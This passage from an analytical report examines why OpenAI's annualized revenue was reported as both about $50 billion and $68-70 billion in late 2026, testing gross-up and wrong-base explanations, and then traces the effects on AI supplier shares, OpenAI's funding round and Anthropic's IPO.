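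The Information puts total growth at 70% instead of 77%. It attributes the number to Friar, who said the run rate had grown by that much from the end of June to the end of September. These accounts all have the same starting point, since the end of June is the beginning of the third quarter, but a different end point could explain the difference. Growth of 77% in three months is about 21% a month, or more than 4% a week. At that pace, OpenAI would have passed 70% around 24 September. Friar may have spoken before the quarter was over, or she may have rounded down.

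鲍 describes the 77% and 107% as growth from a year earlier, which can't be right. A 77% increase to $50 billion would mean OpenAI's annualized revenue was $28 billion in September 2025. You and Bye put it at $13 billion in August 2025, and it was only $21.4 billion at the end of that year.

If the 77% is growth within the quarter, it fits the percentages that OpenAI's executives had given over the summer. The table starts from $28 billion at the end of June ($50 billion divided by 1.77) and compares the growth the company reported with steady growth of 21% a month.

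| Date | Growth since end of June, as reported | Growth at a steady 21% a month | Annualized revenue implied by the reported growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of July | More than 20% | 21% | About $34 billion |
| 19 August | 35% | 36% | About $38 billion |
| End of September | 77% | 77% | Almost $50 billion |

The figures match closely enough that Brockman, Friar and the investor documents could all have been describing one series of numbers. The $28 billion is also close to the $29 billion that OpenAI's second-quarter accounts suggest for the end of June, so the growth rates start from a believable level. The implied $38 billion for 19 August is a little below Bloomberg's "more than $40 billion". The Information's source said the August figure included Azure revenue, which might explain the difference.

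The same method gives a rough idea of where the growth came from. In August, Friar told shareholders that revenue from businesses had overtaken revenue from ChatGPT. With business revenue up 107% and total revenue up 77%, the rest grew by 47% if businesses supplied half of annualized revenue at the end of June, or by 57% if they supplied only 40%. Business revenue grew much faster in both cases, but consumer revenue also grew quickly, which agrees with what Axios' sources had said.

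The figure for the end of July is harder to reconcile. According to 鲍, the documents put annualized revenue then at about $30 billion, compared with about $40 billion in earlier reports. If so, OpenAI grew from $28 billion to $30 billion in July, or about 7%, although Brockman and Friar had both said 20%. It would then have needed to add another $8 billion by 19 August to match the 35% on Friar's slide. If revenue instead grew 20% in July to reach $30 billion, the quarter began at $25 billion, and growth for the whole quarter was about 100% rather than 77%.

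The most likely explanation is a mistake about the date. A figure of about $30 billion fits the start of July well but not the end, and 鲍's article gives the wrong period for the growth rates in the same sentence. Rounding could also have contributed if the documents gave a figure like $33 billion.

But the $30 billion may be the figure for the end of July, in which case the discrepancy predates September. 鲍's *冲刺IPO，OpenAI年化收入已达400亿美元* records that Bloomberg published its figure of more than $40 billion on 13 August. The most recent full month was July, so Bloomberg's sources could have been giving July's run rate. OpenAI would then have shown investors a figure in the autumn about $10 billion lower than the one leaked in the summer for the same month. Azure revenue could explain part of this gap, though $10 billion would be five times the amount suggested by Azure's share of revenue in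 2024.

The accounts differ slightly on the period the figure of almost $50 billion covers. Reuters' source gave it "for September", while the Financial Times and The Information gave it for the end of September. For a company growing 21% a month, the run rate on the last day of a month is about 10% higher than the average for that month. If almost $50 billion was OpenAI's annualized revenue for the whole of September, its run rate on 30 September was nearer $55 billion. If $50 billion was the run rate on the final day, annualized revenue for the whole month was about $45 billion. Both descriptions probably refer to the same number in the same presentation, and the 77% growth rate doesn't show which description is exact.

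### The forecast of $70 billion by the end of the year

On 9 October, the day after the correction, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected its annualized revenue to reach at least $70 billion by the end of 2026. According to Dina's account of the Bloomberg report, people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had given investors this forecast during talks over its latest funding round, and that growth in the enterprise business would supply most of the increase.

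OpenAI presumably calculated the forecast by the same method as the $50 billion, since it gave investors both numbers at around the same time. In that case it was forecasting growth of at least 40% in three months, or about 12% a month, a little more than half the third quarter's monthly rate. Another quarter of 77% growth would have taken OpenAI to about $88 billion. The slowdown is smaller in dollars, from about $22 billion of annualized revenue added in the third quarter to at least $20 billion expected in the fourth.

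For investors who had believed the September reports, the forecast meant that OpenAI would reach $70 billion three months later than they had thought. It also put OpenAI well behind Anthropic, which sources had told Reuters was on course for annualized revenue of $100 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic counts its partner sales gross, but its figure would still be $90 billion or more if reduced by the 6% to 10% that Axios' source suggested.

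None of the outlets that looked into the discrepancy suggested that Axios' sources had passed on a forecast and reporters had mistaken it for current revenue, although the forecast is the same round number as the September figure. That explanation would not account for CNBC's $68 billion, and Axios' sources had also described growth that had already happened.

### Who produced the $70 billion figure

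By the morning of 9 October, six news organizations had explained where the $70 billion figure came from, each citing unnamed people or no source. Their explanations differ on who produced the figure and how.

| Outlet | Who produced the figure | How |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | OpenAI, which indicated it to investors at an event | Mainly through an attempt at a direct comparison with Anthropic |
| Axios | Not specified; "information shared with investors" | By a gross-up, because investors wanted a figure on Anthropic's method |
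| CNBC | Not specified | By counting gross revenue from partners, to allow a comparison with Anthropic |
| Financial Times | OpenAI's own investors | Through attempts at a direct comparison with Anthropic |
| CNN | Not OpenAI | Probably through a wish to compare the two companies |
| The Information | One unnamed investor | By an estimate, after Friar said the run rate had grown 70% |

A source familiar with the documents told CNN that the figure had not come from OpenAI. *Tech Hisseleri, OpenAI Gelir Raporu Sonrası Düştü* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish article that seems to follow CNN's, includes the word "probably" in the source's explanation. So the source was sure that OpenAI had not supplied the number but was guessing at why somebody else had.

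Reuters and CNN directly conflict over where the figure came from. Reuters' account, that OpenAI indicated to investors that its run rate was approaching $70 billion, would mean that the figure came from OpenAI. The Financial Times and The Information agree with CNN that it came from investors. They differ from each other only on whether one investor or several produced it, and several people could easily have repeated one investor's estimate before reporters heard it. The Axios and CNBC reports are consistent with either account. "Information shared with investors" could have come from OpenAI, a bank or another investor, and Mills does not say which.

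Five of the six outlets agree that the method was meant to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, but The Information's account differs. Applying Friar's 70% growth rate to an earlier figure would have updated the run rate without adding partner sales. An investor could have done both by applying the growth rate to a figure that already included partner sales. None of the six accounts includes a calculation showing whether either method produces $68 billion.

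Nearly all the accounts could be true if events went as follows. Friar told investors at an event that the run rate had grown 70% since June. One investor, wanting a figure to compare with Anthropic's, calculated a total of about $68 billion and passed it on. People who had attended the event, or heard about it, then told reporters that OpenAI had indicated the total. In that case, Reuters was right that OpenAI had discussed its growth at an event, but wrong that the company had put its run rate near $70 billion. CNN's source was right that the dollar figure did not come from OpenAI.

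This sequence is a reconstruction, and no outlet has reported all of it. The main evidence for it is that Axios' first report gave growth of "more than 70%" alongside the $70 billion figure. The Information attributes the same growth rate to Friar, which suggests that Axios' sources had heard her statement or a summary of it. The reconstruction also explains how a correct growth rate and an incorrect dollar figure appeared in the same article.

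The alternative is that OpenAI grossed up the number itself and showed it to investors who had asked for one. Reuters' account would then be accurate, and the Financial Times, CNN and The Information would be wrong about the number's origin. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sources are anonymous and may overlap. People close to OpenAI also had a motive to blame someone else for the mistake, and Hürriyet Daily News calls the explanation given to CNBC "an apparent pushback". But investors who had spread a bad estimate had a motive to say that they got it from the company. On balance The Information's version is more convincing because it is the most specific. It gives the executive's name, the growth rate and the period, and the investor documents roughly support all three details.

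OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg on the forecast and, according to Kalaycı's article, declined to comment on the discrepancy. It did not respond to Reuters. The Information reported that OpenAI had not disputed the earlier figures, although the September reports overstated its annualized revenue by more than a third while it was in talks with investors.

For nine days, the public had no correction from OpenAI, the one party that certainly knew the right number, though investors who received the documents could see the figure of almost $50 billion for themselves. OpenAI's silence is not evidence that it supplied the $70 billion figure or approved of it. The company had also declined to comment on the $40 billion figure in August, so it may have a policy of not commenting on leaks.

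## Two explanations of the gap and how the numbers test them

The reporting supports two explanations of the $18 billion gap. The first is a gross-up, in which somebody added the cloud companies' sales of OpenAI's models so that OpenAI's figure would match Anthropic's method. If so, the $68 billion may have been sound but badly labeled. The second is a wrong base, in which somebody applied the growth of the whole third quarter to a figure from the middle of that quarter. That would make the $68 billion wrong by any method.

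More sources support the gross-up explanation, including the people who spoke to Mills and the anonymous source in Wheatley's October article. A gross-up would also help explain OpenAI's silence, since OpenAI would have little reason to dispute a number that is correct under its rival's method.

The best argument that partner sales explain the gap is that OpenAI's figure leaves so many of them out. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its Azure sales around April, so by September those sales added nothing to OpenAI's revenue. According to Reuters, OpenAI's figure also omits sales through Amazon and Google. An investor counting partner sales in full would therefore have added everything customers spent through the three clouds, and $18 billion of such spending would account for the whole gap.

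### The case for a wrong base

No source states the wrong-base explanation in full. It is an inference from two published figures: the 70% growth that Friar reported for the third quarter, and the $40 billion of annualized revenue that Bloomberg had reported in mid-August. Multiplying them gives CNBC's figure exactly:

$40 billion × 1.70 = $68 billion

But the quarter was already half over by mid-August. Friar's slide that month showed annualized revenue up 35% since the end of June, a rate that the investor research site Sacra also gives in Sacra's *OpenAI*. OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of June was therefore about $40 billion ÷ 1.35, or $29.6 billion. Applying the 70% to that base gives the other reported figure:

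$29.6 billion × 1.70 = $50.4 billion

So the same growth rate produces both numbers, depending on the base it is applied to. Anyone who started from $40 billion counted the growth of July and early August twice, which amounts to assuming that OpenAI grew 130% in a single quarter.

Two reports each supply part of the wrong-base explanation. According to Dina's summary, The Information's source traced the $70 billion to one investor's estimate, made after Friar gave the 70% growth rate, but the summary does not give the investor's starting figure. 鲍 reports that OpenAI's documents put annualized revenue at about $30 billion, where earlier reports had said about $40 billion. These are the two amounts this explanation requires, although 鲍 dates the $30 billion to the end of July, which is probably a month too late.

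The mistake would have been easy to make. In August, OpenAI told investors that growth had accelerated since July but gave them no supporting numbers, as Wheatley reported at the time. Investors who later heard a growth rate had to find their own starting figure, and the $40 billion was the latest one available. Bloomberg published that figure on 13 August, but Sacra dates it to July, and anyone who saw that date could have taken it for the level at the start of the quarter.

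A gross-up could produce the same match only by coincidence. If OpenAI's grossed-up revenue also grew 70% during the quarter and ended at $68 billion, it was $40 billion at the end of June, the same figure that Bloomberg published for mid-August.

### How large partner sales would have to be

A gross-up adds back whatever part of each partner sale the reported figure omits, so its size is easy to calculate:

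gap = partner sales × share of each sale that the figure omits

That share is usually the partner's cut. According to Reuters' analysis, half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through partners, who kept about 16% of that half. Axios' source put the effect on Anthropic's total revenue at 6% to 10%. If OpenAI had the same sales mix and terms, $50 billion of net revenue would be $53 billion to $56 billion gross, which would explain at most a third of the gap.

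The table shows what an $18 billion gap would require under other terms. Direct sales are the $68 billion minus partner sales.

| Share of each partner sale that OpenAI's figure omits | Partner sales needed | Direct sales |
|---|---|---|
| 16%, Anthropic's fee | $112.5 billion | Impossible |
| 26% | $68 billion | None |
| 50% | $36 billion | $32 billion |
| 80%, Microsoft's terms until April | $22.5 billion | $45.5 billion |
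| 100%, Microsoft's terms since then | $18 billion | $50 billion |

At Anthropic's fee, partner sales would have to far exceed the $68 billion total to account for the $18 billion gap. Even if OpenAI sold nothing directly, partners would have to keep 26% of every sale. Their share would have to be much higher than that because ChatGPT subscriptions are a large direct business, so only terms like Microsoft's could explain the gap.

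But adding Azure sales at the new terms is not really a gross-up. A gross-up usually divides a lab's net revenue from partner sales by the share the lab keeps. OpenAI's net revenue and share from Azure sales are both now zero, so the division is undefined. An investor could not have worked out the missing amount from OpenAI's accounts and would have needed Microsoft's sales figures.

The result would also be misleading to compare with Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic keeps about $84 of every $100 that customers spend through its partners, while OpenAI keeps nothing from spending on its models through Azure. Counting both amounts as revenue would hide this difference. An investor might still want the total to gauge demand for OpenAI's models, but it would be a poor measure of what OpenAI earns.

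### OpenAI's $8 billion claim about Anthropic

OpenAI has argued that the choice of method matters much more than the 6% to 10% suggests. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s $852 billion valuation is under scrutiny from its own investors* reports that OpenAI's then chief revenue officer accused Anthropic of counting partner sales gross and so overstating its $30 billion of annualized revenue by $8 billion.

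An $8 billion overstatement would be 27% of the $30 billion total, which doesn't fit what Reuters found. With half of the total coming through partners, they would have to keep 53% of each sale to account for an overstatement that large. If they kept 16%, the overstatement would be $2.4 billion. The officer may have assumed that Anthropic's partners keep a share closer to what Microsoft kept from OpenAI, though the article's summary of the accusation includes no calculation.

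The claim still matters here, because it offers another route to $68 billion. If $30 billion gross was really $22 billion net, an investor could have applied the same ratio to OpenAI:

$50 billion × 30 ÷ 22 = $68.2 billion

This would be a crude way to gross up OpenAI's revenue, since the ratio supposedly describes Anthropic's partners, not OpenAI's. But it would quickly produce the "direct comparison" that the Financial Times described. No source reports that anyone did this, and the match may be a coincidence.

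Two simple calculations with published numbers both give $68 billion, so the result of 40 × 1.70 is less decisive evidence for the wrong-base explanation. That explanation is still the better of the two. The Information's source connected the estimate with Friar's statement, but an investor who already knew that OpenAI's own figure was $50 billion would not have needed her growth rate. The wrong-base explanation also doesn't depend on a disputed claim about Anthropic's accounts.

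### Microsoft's and Amazon's sales of OpenAI models

Whether $18 billion of partner sales is plausible depends mostly on how much Microsoft sold, because it had exclusive rights to resell the models until April. The best available figure is from mid-2024, when The Information reported that Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to the models, had recently reached $1 billion in annualized revenue. OpenAI's share of Azure sales was then about $170 million a year. That is 17% of $1 billion, close enough to the 20% in the companies' agreement to make the $1 billion figure believable.

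Azure sales would have had to grow eighteenfold by September 2026 to account for the whole gap. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew almost fifteenfold over the same period, from $3.4 billion to $50 billion. If Azure's sales had grown as fast, they would have reached about $15 billion, and Amazon and Google would have needed to supply only $3 billion more.

So the size of the gap alone doesn't rule out adding partner sales in full. But there are reasons to doubt that Azure's sales grew as fast as OpenAI's revenue. PYMNTS reports that Bloomberg attributed OpenAI's acceleration in the summer partly to its coding software, along with subscriptions and a new advertising business. Consumer subscriptions and advertising in ChatGPT don't pass through Azure. According to The Information, OpenAI's direct sales of model access had also overtaken Azure's by mid-2024, after tripling in less than a year.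 If Azure's sales grew only half as much as OpenAI's revenue, they were a little over $7 billion, less than half the amount this explanation requires.

None of the reports on the gap gives a figure for Amazon's or Google's sales of OpenAI models. The agreement that allowed such sales was only five months old at the end of September. A popular product could reach several billion dollars of annualized revenue in that time, but no one has published evidence that these sales did.

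OpenAI has agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Azure and $138 billion from Amazon over several years, according to Sacra. These purchases do not belong in this calculation because they are OpenAI's costs. Mistaking them for sales of OpenAI's models would make partner sales of $18 billion look small.

The same goes for the 20% of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft. Storyboard18's *Leaked papers reveal scale of OpenAI’s payments to Microsoft* uses that percentage to calculate revenue of at least $4.33 billion for OpenAI in the first three quarters of 2025, which corresponds to payments of about $870 million. The payments were based on OpenAI's revenue, so they can't be used to estimate what Azure's customers spent on the models. A gross-up wouldn't add the payments to OpenAI's revenue either, because OpenAI already counts its revenue before subtracting them.

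### What the quarterly accounts imply

Recognized revenue provides a separate way to test the base. If annualized revenue rises steadily through a quarter, the revenue booked for that quarter should be about one-fourth of the average annualized figure.

OpenAI's second-quarter revenue shows that $40 billion was too high an estimate of its annualized revenue at the end of June. Annualized revenue was about $24 billion in March. A rise to $40 billion by the end of June would have produced about $8 billion of revenue in the second quarter. OpenAI reported $6.7 billion, close to the $6.6 billion that a rise to $29 billion would have produced.

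The same method gives two predictions for the third quarter.

| Change in annualized revenue during the quarter | Average level | Recognized revenue | Growth from the second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $29 billion to $50 billion | $39.5 billion | About $9.9 billion | 47% |
| $40 billion to $68 billion | $54 billion | $13.5 billion | 101% |

The estimate depends somewhat on how revenue rose during the quarter. If it grew by a constant percentage, the levels in the first row give $9.6 billion for the quarter, because more of the increase came late. If the $50 billion was September's revenue multiplied by 12, rather than the rate on the last day, they give about $10.5 billion. These estimates put growth between 44% and 57%, still far below 101%.

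OpenAI has not published third-quarter accounts, but Landymore, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports a leaked figure of 50% revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, so third-quarter revenue would be just over $10 billion, close to the prediction for a base of $29 billion.

This works only if the 50% refers to recognized revenue, which the article does not specify. A comparison of total revenue in the two quarters is the more natural reading of growth "between" them, and the closeness of the result to $10 billion supports it. The 50% could instead refer to annualized revenue, which the article discusses just before, but not to its growth from the end of June to the end of September, because Friar gave 70% for that period and the investor documents gave 77%. If it describes annualized revenue between some other pair of dates, it does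 not help here.

If so, the leaked growth rate helps confirm the lower figures, since it appeared two months after the investor documents and in a different newspaper. It isn't fully independent evidence, because all the figures probably came from OpenAI.

The test shows that OpenAI's revenue, as the company counts it, grew from about $29 billion, not $40 billion. It can't show whether somebody later added partner sales to the result, because OpenAI's accounts exclude those sales and would look the same whether the $68 billion came from a gross-up or from a wrong base. But anyone who applied Friar's 70% to $40 billion, in the belief that it was OpenAI's own revenue at the end of June, would have been wrong by about $18 billion.

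### How both explanations can be true

By Dina's account, The Information's source said the $40 billion also included Azure revenue that OpenAI no longer received. An investor who applied the 70% to it would have both used the wrong date and included partner revenue. People could then have truthfully said that the $68 billion included partner revenue, even if most of the gap came from the wrong date.

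How much of the gap each explanation accounts for depends on the Azure revenue in the $40 billion, which nobody has reported. If Azure still supplied 5%, as in mid-2024, it accounted for $2 billion, and OpenAI's own annualized revenue in mid-August was $38 billion. Dividing that by 1.35 gives about $28 billion at the end of June, and 77% growth from there gives almost $50 billion at the end of September. The gap then breaks down as follows.

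| Cause | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Growth before mid-August, counted twice | +$17 billion |
| Azure revenue in the $40 billion, increased by 70% | +$3 billion |
| Use of 70% growth instead of 77% | −$2 billion |
| Total | $18 billion |

In this version, partner revenue is a minor part of the gap. But Sacra says OpenAI's annualized revenue excludes licensing revenue from Microsoft. OpenAI described its figure that way in June 2025, so Sacra may be repeating an old description. If that description also fits the August figure, the wrong date accounts for almost all of the gap.

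Another version gives partner sales a much larger role. At Microsoft's old rate of 20%, $2 billion of revenue for OpenAI represents $10 billion of spending by Azure's customers. If the $40 billion included all of that spending, it would have combined about $30 billion of OpenAI's own revenue with $10 billion of Azure sales. If both had then grown by 70%, they would have reached $51 billion and $17 billion, and the $68 billion would be a true total of direct and partner sales. The $10 billion would also explain why the investor documents, according to 鲍, gave $30 billion where earlier reports had given $40 billion.

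This version is hard to reconcile with the reported growth rates. It would put OpenAI's own annualized revenue at only $30 billion in July or mid-August, hardly above its level at the end of June, although Brockman reported growth of more than 20% for July and Friar reported 35% by 19 August. The Information's source also described the Azure component as revenue that OpenAI used to receive, which fits OpenAI's 20% share much better than Microsoft's total sales. For this version to be right, both executives' growth rates and the source's description would have to be wrong.

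Most likely, then, an investor who wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic started from the $40 billion and added growth that the figure already included. The wish to compare the two companies may explain why so many sources called the result a gross-up. Figures for Azure, Amazon and Google sales at the end of September could overturn this conclusion, especially if they totaled about $18 billion.

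### Accounting judgment and fault

Before the $70 billion report appeared, McKenna, the accounting professor, said that both labs' methods can be right. In the same Axios article, Lucas Ward, chief executive of the financial verification company Oath, called accounting "more of an art than a science."

They would tolerate a careful, clearly labeled gross-up. That tolerance is limited for Azure sales, because OpenAI regarded Microsoft as the principal in them and so could not have booked them gross under the accounting rules. Judgment can't justify using the wrong base, because a growth rate measured from the end of June has to start from the end-of-June figure, however the company counts its revenue.

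Who was at fault also depends on which explanation is right. If the $68 billion was a valid gross-up, the main failure was that somebody passed the number on, or reporters published it, without saying that it included partner sales. It would have been reasonable to compare that figure with Anthropic's $65 billion, apart from the difference in dates, but misleading to compare it with OpenAI's earlier $40 billion unless that figure had counted partner sales the same way.

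If the investor used the wrong base, the gap came from an arithmetic mistake that news outlets repeated. The comparison with Anthropic was then also false, since OpenAI had not come close to catching up. In that case, the reporters share some of the blame, because Friar's 35% had been public for over a month and was enough to show that annualized revenue could not have been $40 billion at the start of the quarter. OpenAI made the mistake more likely by giving investors growth rates without dollar amounts, and it did not correct the error, though one sentence would have been enough.

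Fault also depends on who produced the number. An outside investor could easily have used the wrong base, because the $40 billion was public and the figure for June was not, but would have struggled to do a proper gross-up without Microsoft's sales figures. OpenAI knew its own revenue in June and is unlikely to have confused it with August's. If Reuters is right that OpenAI indicated the $70 billion to investors, a gross-up becomes the more likely explanation. It would then matter whether OpenAI told those investors that the number included sales from which it earned little or nothing. If it did not, it gave people who were deciding whether to buy its shares a figure more than a third above its own revenue, which would be a far more serious failure than an investor's bad estimate.

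## Share prices, fundraising and Anthropic's listing, October to November 2026

US shares were already slipping on 8 October when the Financial Times published its report, and technology shares then fell faster. The Nasdaq Composite, which technology companies dominate, closed 345 points lower at 27,193, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Sinks 345 Points as OpenAI Revenue Woes Weigh on Tech Stocks*. That was a fall of 1.25%, and Wheatley calls the day the index's worst since mid-August. 鲍 gives 1.4%, which doesn't match the closing level and may come from earlier in the session, when the index was at one point down 1.5%.

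Companies that supply AI data centers fell much further than the index.

| Company | Main business | Change on 8 October |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Optoelectronics | Optical components | −13% |
| Coherent | Optical components | −9.6% |
| CoreWeave | Renting out AI computing | −8% |
| Oracle | Cloud computing and databases | −5.5% |
| Intel | Chips | −5.3% |
| Micron | Memory chips | −4.8% |
| Broadcom | Custom and networking chips | −4% |
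| AMD | AI and other chips | −3.9% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −2.9% |

Kiplinger and Wheatley give matching figures for Nvidia and AMD. The figures for the two optical companies come from 鲍.

Other news also weighed on the market that day. US crude oil rose 3.6% to $91.49 a barrel after reports that the Trump administration was considering large-scale military operations against Iran, which the president denied in the afternoon. The yield on 30-year US government bonds touched a 24-year high before easing. The headline of dpa-AFX's *U.S. Stocks Close Mostly Lower On Spike In Oil Prices* (2026) attributes the fall to oil rather than OpenAI. The Austrian news agency APA's *US-Börsen schließen überwiegend tiefer, Nasdaq unter Druck* (2026) calls the OpenAI report the trigger for the Nasdaq's fall.

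The OpenAI report is by far the best explanation for the fall in AI suppliers' shares. Oil and Iran probably explain some of the weak opening across the market, but they can't easily explain why the Dow Jones index of large, mostly older companies rose 0.1% while makers of optical components lost around a tenth of their value. Bond yields also ended the day lower, which normally helps fast-growing companies.

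### How OpenAI's revenue affects its suppliers

OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, so investors who doubt its sales usually sell shares in the companies that depend on it. OpenAI rents most of its computing under multi-year contracts. Its suppliers borrow to build data centers and buy chips for them, expecting to repay the loans from OpenAI's payments.

CoreWeave, for example, said in September 2025 that its contracts with OpenAI were worth up to $22.4 billion. Two months earlier it had arranged a $2.6 billion loan to buy equipment for its work for OpenAI, mostly servers built around Nvidia's chips. The lenders are relying on OpenAI to pay CoreWeave, and OpenAI is relying on future sales or new money from investors. Optical-component makers are further removed from OpenAI. They sell the parts that carry data between chips, so they need new data centers to keep being built.

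Debt makes the supplier's shares especially sensitive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a supplier buys $10 billion of chips with $8 billion of borrowed money and $2 billion of its own.

| | Customer pays in full | Customer pays 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Payments over five years | $15 billion | $12 billion |
| Running costs | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Interest | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Repayment of the loan | $8 billion | $8 billion |
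| Left for shareholders | $3 billion | nothing |

A shortfall of one-fifth wipes out the shareholders' $2 billion, but the lenders are repaid in full. The chipmaker has already received its $10 billion and loses only future orders. This may partly explain why CoreWeave's shares fell almost three times as far as Nvidia's on 8 October.

Wheatley notes that Oracle also has contracts with OpenAI worth billions of dollars, but Oracle had other problems too. Related headlines on the page of 鲍's article include one from 19 September about an $18 billion AI loan for Oracle that was selling poorly even at a discount, and one from 7 October about a large Oracle data center that might not get electricity. Some of Oracle's 5.5% fall may reflect those problems, which would have made investors quicker to sell on bad news about a major customer.

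OpenAI's commitments are large compared with either revenue figure. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* that OpenAI told investors in February it was aiming for about $600 billion of total computing spending by 2030. Spread evenly over the five years from 2026, that is $120 billion a year, which is 2.4 times annualized revenue of $50 billion and about 1.8 times $68 billion. The suppliers therefore needed OpenAI to grow a great deal even if the September figure had been right. OpenAI expects to lose about $280 billion in total by 2030, 鲍 reports, and investors will have to cover much of that.

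### Was the fall justified?

Investors gave weight to annualized revenue, which the Financial Times, as quoted by Kiplinger, called "the most important indicator of overall demand for AI". On 8 October, OpenAI's annualized revenue was reported to be 26% lower than investors had believed. Analysts cited in *“AI鬼故事”再现？* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, asked whether spending of hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure could last if a leading AI company earned less than the market had thought. 鲍 adds that the cost of tokens had kept falling. If token prices fall too, usage has to rise to keep revenue level.

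The counterargument is that OpenAI's business had not got worse. Its annualized revenue still grew 77% in the third quarter, and people familiar with the figures attributed the gap to a difference in counting. 金融界 argues that this explanation limited the fall. An investor who had missed the September reports and remembered Bloomberg's $40 billion figure from August would have read "almost $50 billion" as good news.

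The counting argument depends on the gross-up explanation. If customers spent the extra $18 billion on OpenAI's models through cloud companies, those models needed chips to run on, and Nvidia's sales did not depend on who booked the revenue. Oracle and CoreWeave differed because OpenAI pays them from its own income, which was $50 billion by either account. But the $68 billion more likely came from applying a growth rate to the wrong base. In that case nobody spent most of the $18 billion, and investors who believed the $68 billion figure had overestimated demand for every supplier.

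OpenAI's growth is a better argument against the fall, though it shows only that the damage was small. At the third quarter's growth rate of 77%, OpenAI would need about seven weeks to get from $50 billion to $68 billion. At the slower rate in its own forecast, it would need up to three months. That delay matters little to a supplier whose contracts run for several years. It would justify a modest fall in share prices, perhaps one like Nvidia's, but hardly one of 13%.

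Investors may also have concluded that other AI revenue figures were less reliable than they had assumed, because nobody publicly corrected this one for nine days. That is a sensible reason to pay less for shares in companies whose loans depend on such figures, even if OpenAI's growth was exactly as reported.

The fall in shares may partly have reversed gains based on the mistaken $70 billion figure. The Nasdaq set a record on 6 October, a week after Axios published the figure, but many other things moved the index that week, and the timing alone doesn't show how much of the rise came from OpenAI.

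### OpenAI's funding round in October

The correction came while OpenAI was asking investors for money. In March it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. In September it began seeking about $30 billion more at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, which looks very different against the old revenue figure than against the new one.

| | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
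|---|---|---|---|
| March round | $852 billion | $24 billion | 35.5 |
| First price, using the September reports | $1.4 trillion | $68 billion | 20.6 |
| First price, using the corrected figure | $1.4 trillion | $50 billion | 28 |
| Price after the cut in October | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | 25 |

On 22 October, CNBC and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had lowered the price to $1.25 trillion, excluding the new money. According to Dina, the Financial Times had seen documents about the round and reported that some investors had resisted the higher price. Dina doesn't link their resistance to the revenue correction.

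The size of the cut also suggests that the correction was not the main cause. Investors willing to pay 20.6 times revenue would have wanted a valuation of about $1.03 trillion once they learned that revenue was $50 billion, but OpenAI lowered its price by only 11%. People negotiating to invest had probably seen the $50 billion figure in OpenAI's own presentation, so they may have learned little from the newspaper report. They could still have objected that 28 times revenue was too much.

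At that point OpenAI still seemed close to raising up to $30 billion. Investors from the United Arab Emirates were leading the round with Coatue, a US investment firm, and OpenAI was also negotiating for computing capacity in the Emirates. It presented the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock market listing and asked investors to sign by the end of the following week.

On 30 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its fundraising target to about $20 billion because some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had raised less than half of the original $30 billion.

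The revenue correction could have had an indirect effect here because it had helped push AI shares down, though its contribution was fairly small. By 30 October the Nasdaq was 7.8% below its record, and the fall of 8 October accounted for only about a sixth of that. The index lost 2.9% on 30 October alone, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, had dropped 12% the day before, after its results.

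OpenAI wanted to finish the round before Anthropic listed its shares because the two companies compete for money from similar investors. Anthropic had published its prospectus on 26 October.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in its initial public offering (IPO) on 18 November, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The price was above the planned range of $70 to $78, and Anthropic increased the number of shares from 825 million to 980 million, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. The IPO broke the record for money raised, set in June by SpaceX, which had raised about $75 billion at a higher valuation of $1.77 trillion.

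Reports of how much Anthropic raised range from $79 billion to $118 billion because they count different things:

- **$79.4 billion** is what Anthropic received for the roughly 956 million shares it sold itself.
- **$81 billion** also includes shares sold by existing holders, as Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, explains.
- **About $105 billion** is Anthropic's $79.4 billion plus $26 billion of non-voting stock, which seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy at the same price.
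- **$118 billion** is the most Anthropic could receive, if the banks running the sale used their option to take extra shares.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That valued the company at nearly $1.8 trillion. In early October, the research firm New Constructs had called the planned listing the most absurd IPO of 2026 and valued Anthropic at about $150 billion, 鲍 reports, while others had expected a valuation of $2 trillion.

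Investors in the sale paid more than Anthropic had first asked, despite the fall in technology shares and the removal of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, earlier in November. This shows that the October correction had not turned investors against AI labs in general.

Anthropic could also offer them published accounts, which OpenAI could not. An amended filing in early November gave third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Multiplied by four, that is $68 billion, which fits the $65 billion of annualized revenue that Anthropic had reported for the end of July. The $68 billion is also, by coincidence, the figure CNBC had given for OpenAI.

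The offer price valued Anthropic at about 22 times that $68 billion. Counting partner sales net would have lowered Anthropic's revenue by 6% to 10%, according to the estimate Axios obtained, and raised the multiple to about 23.5 to 24.5. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was probably just over $10 billion. On the same annualized basis, its price of $1.25 trillion was about 31 times revenue, so OpenAI was more expensive relative to revenue whichever method Anthropic used.

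### Anthropic's case for gross reporting

Anthropic's prospectus counts sales through cloud companies gross, and the company's justification is that it is the principal in those sales.

The computing commitments in the filing help Anthropic's case. Rijo reports that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models. Because these commitments are so large, Anthropic bears much of the closest thing this business has to inventory risk.

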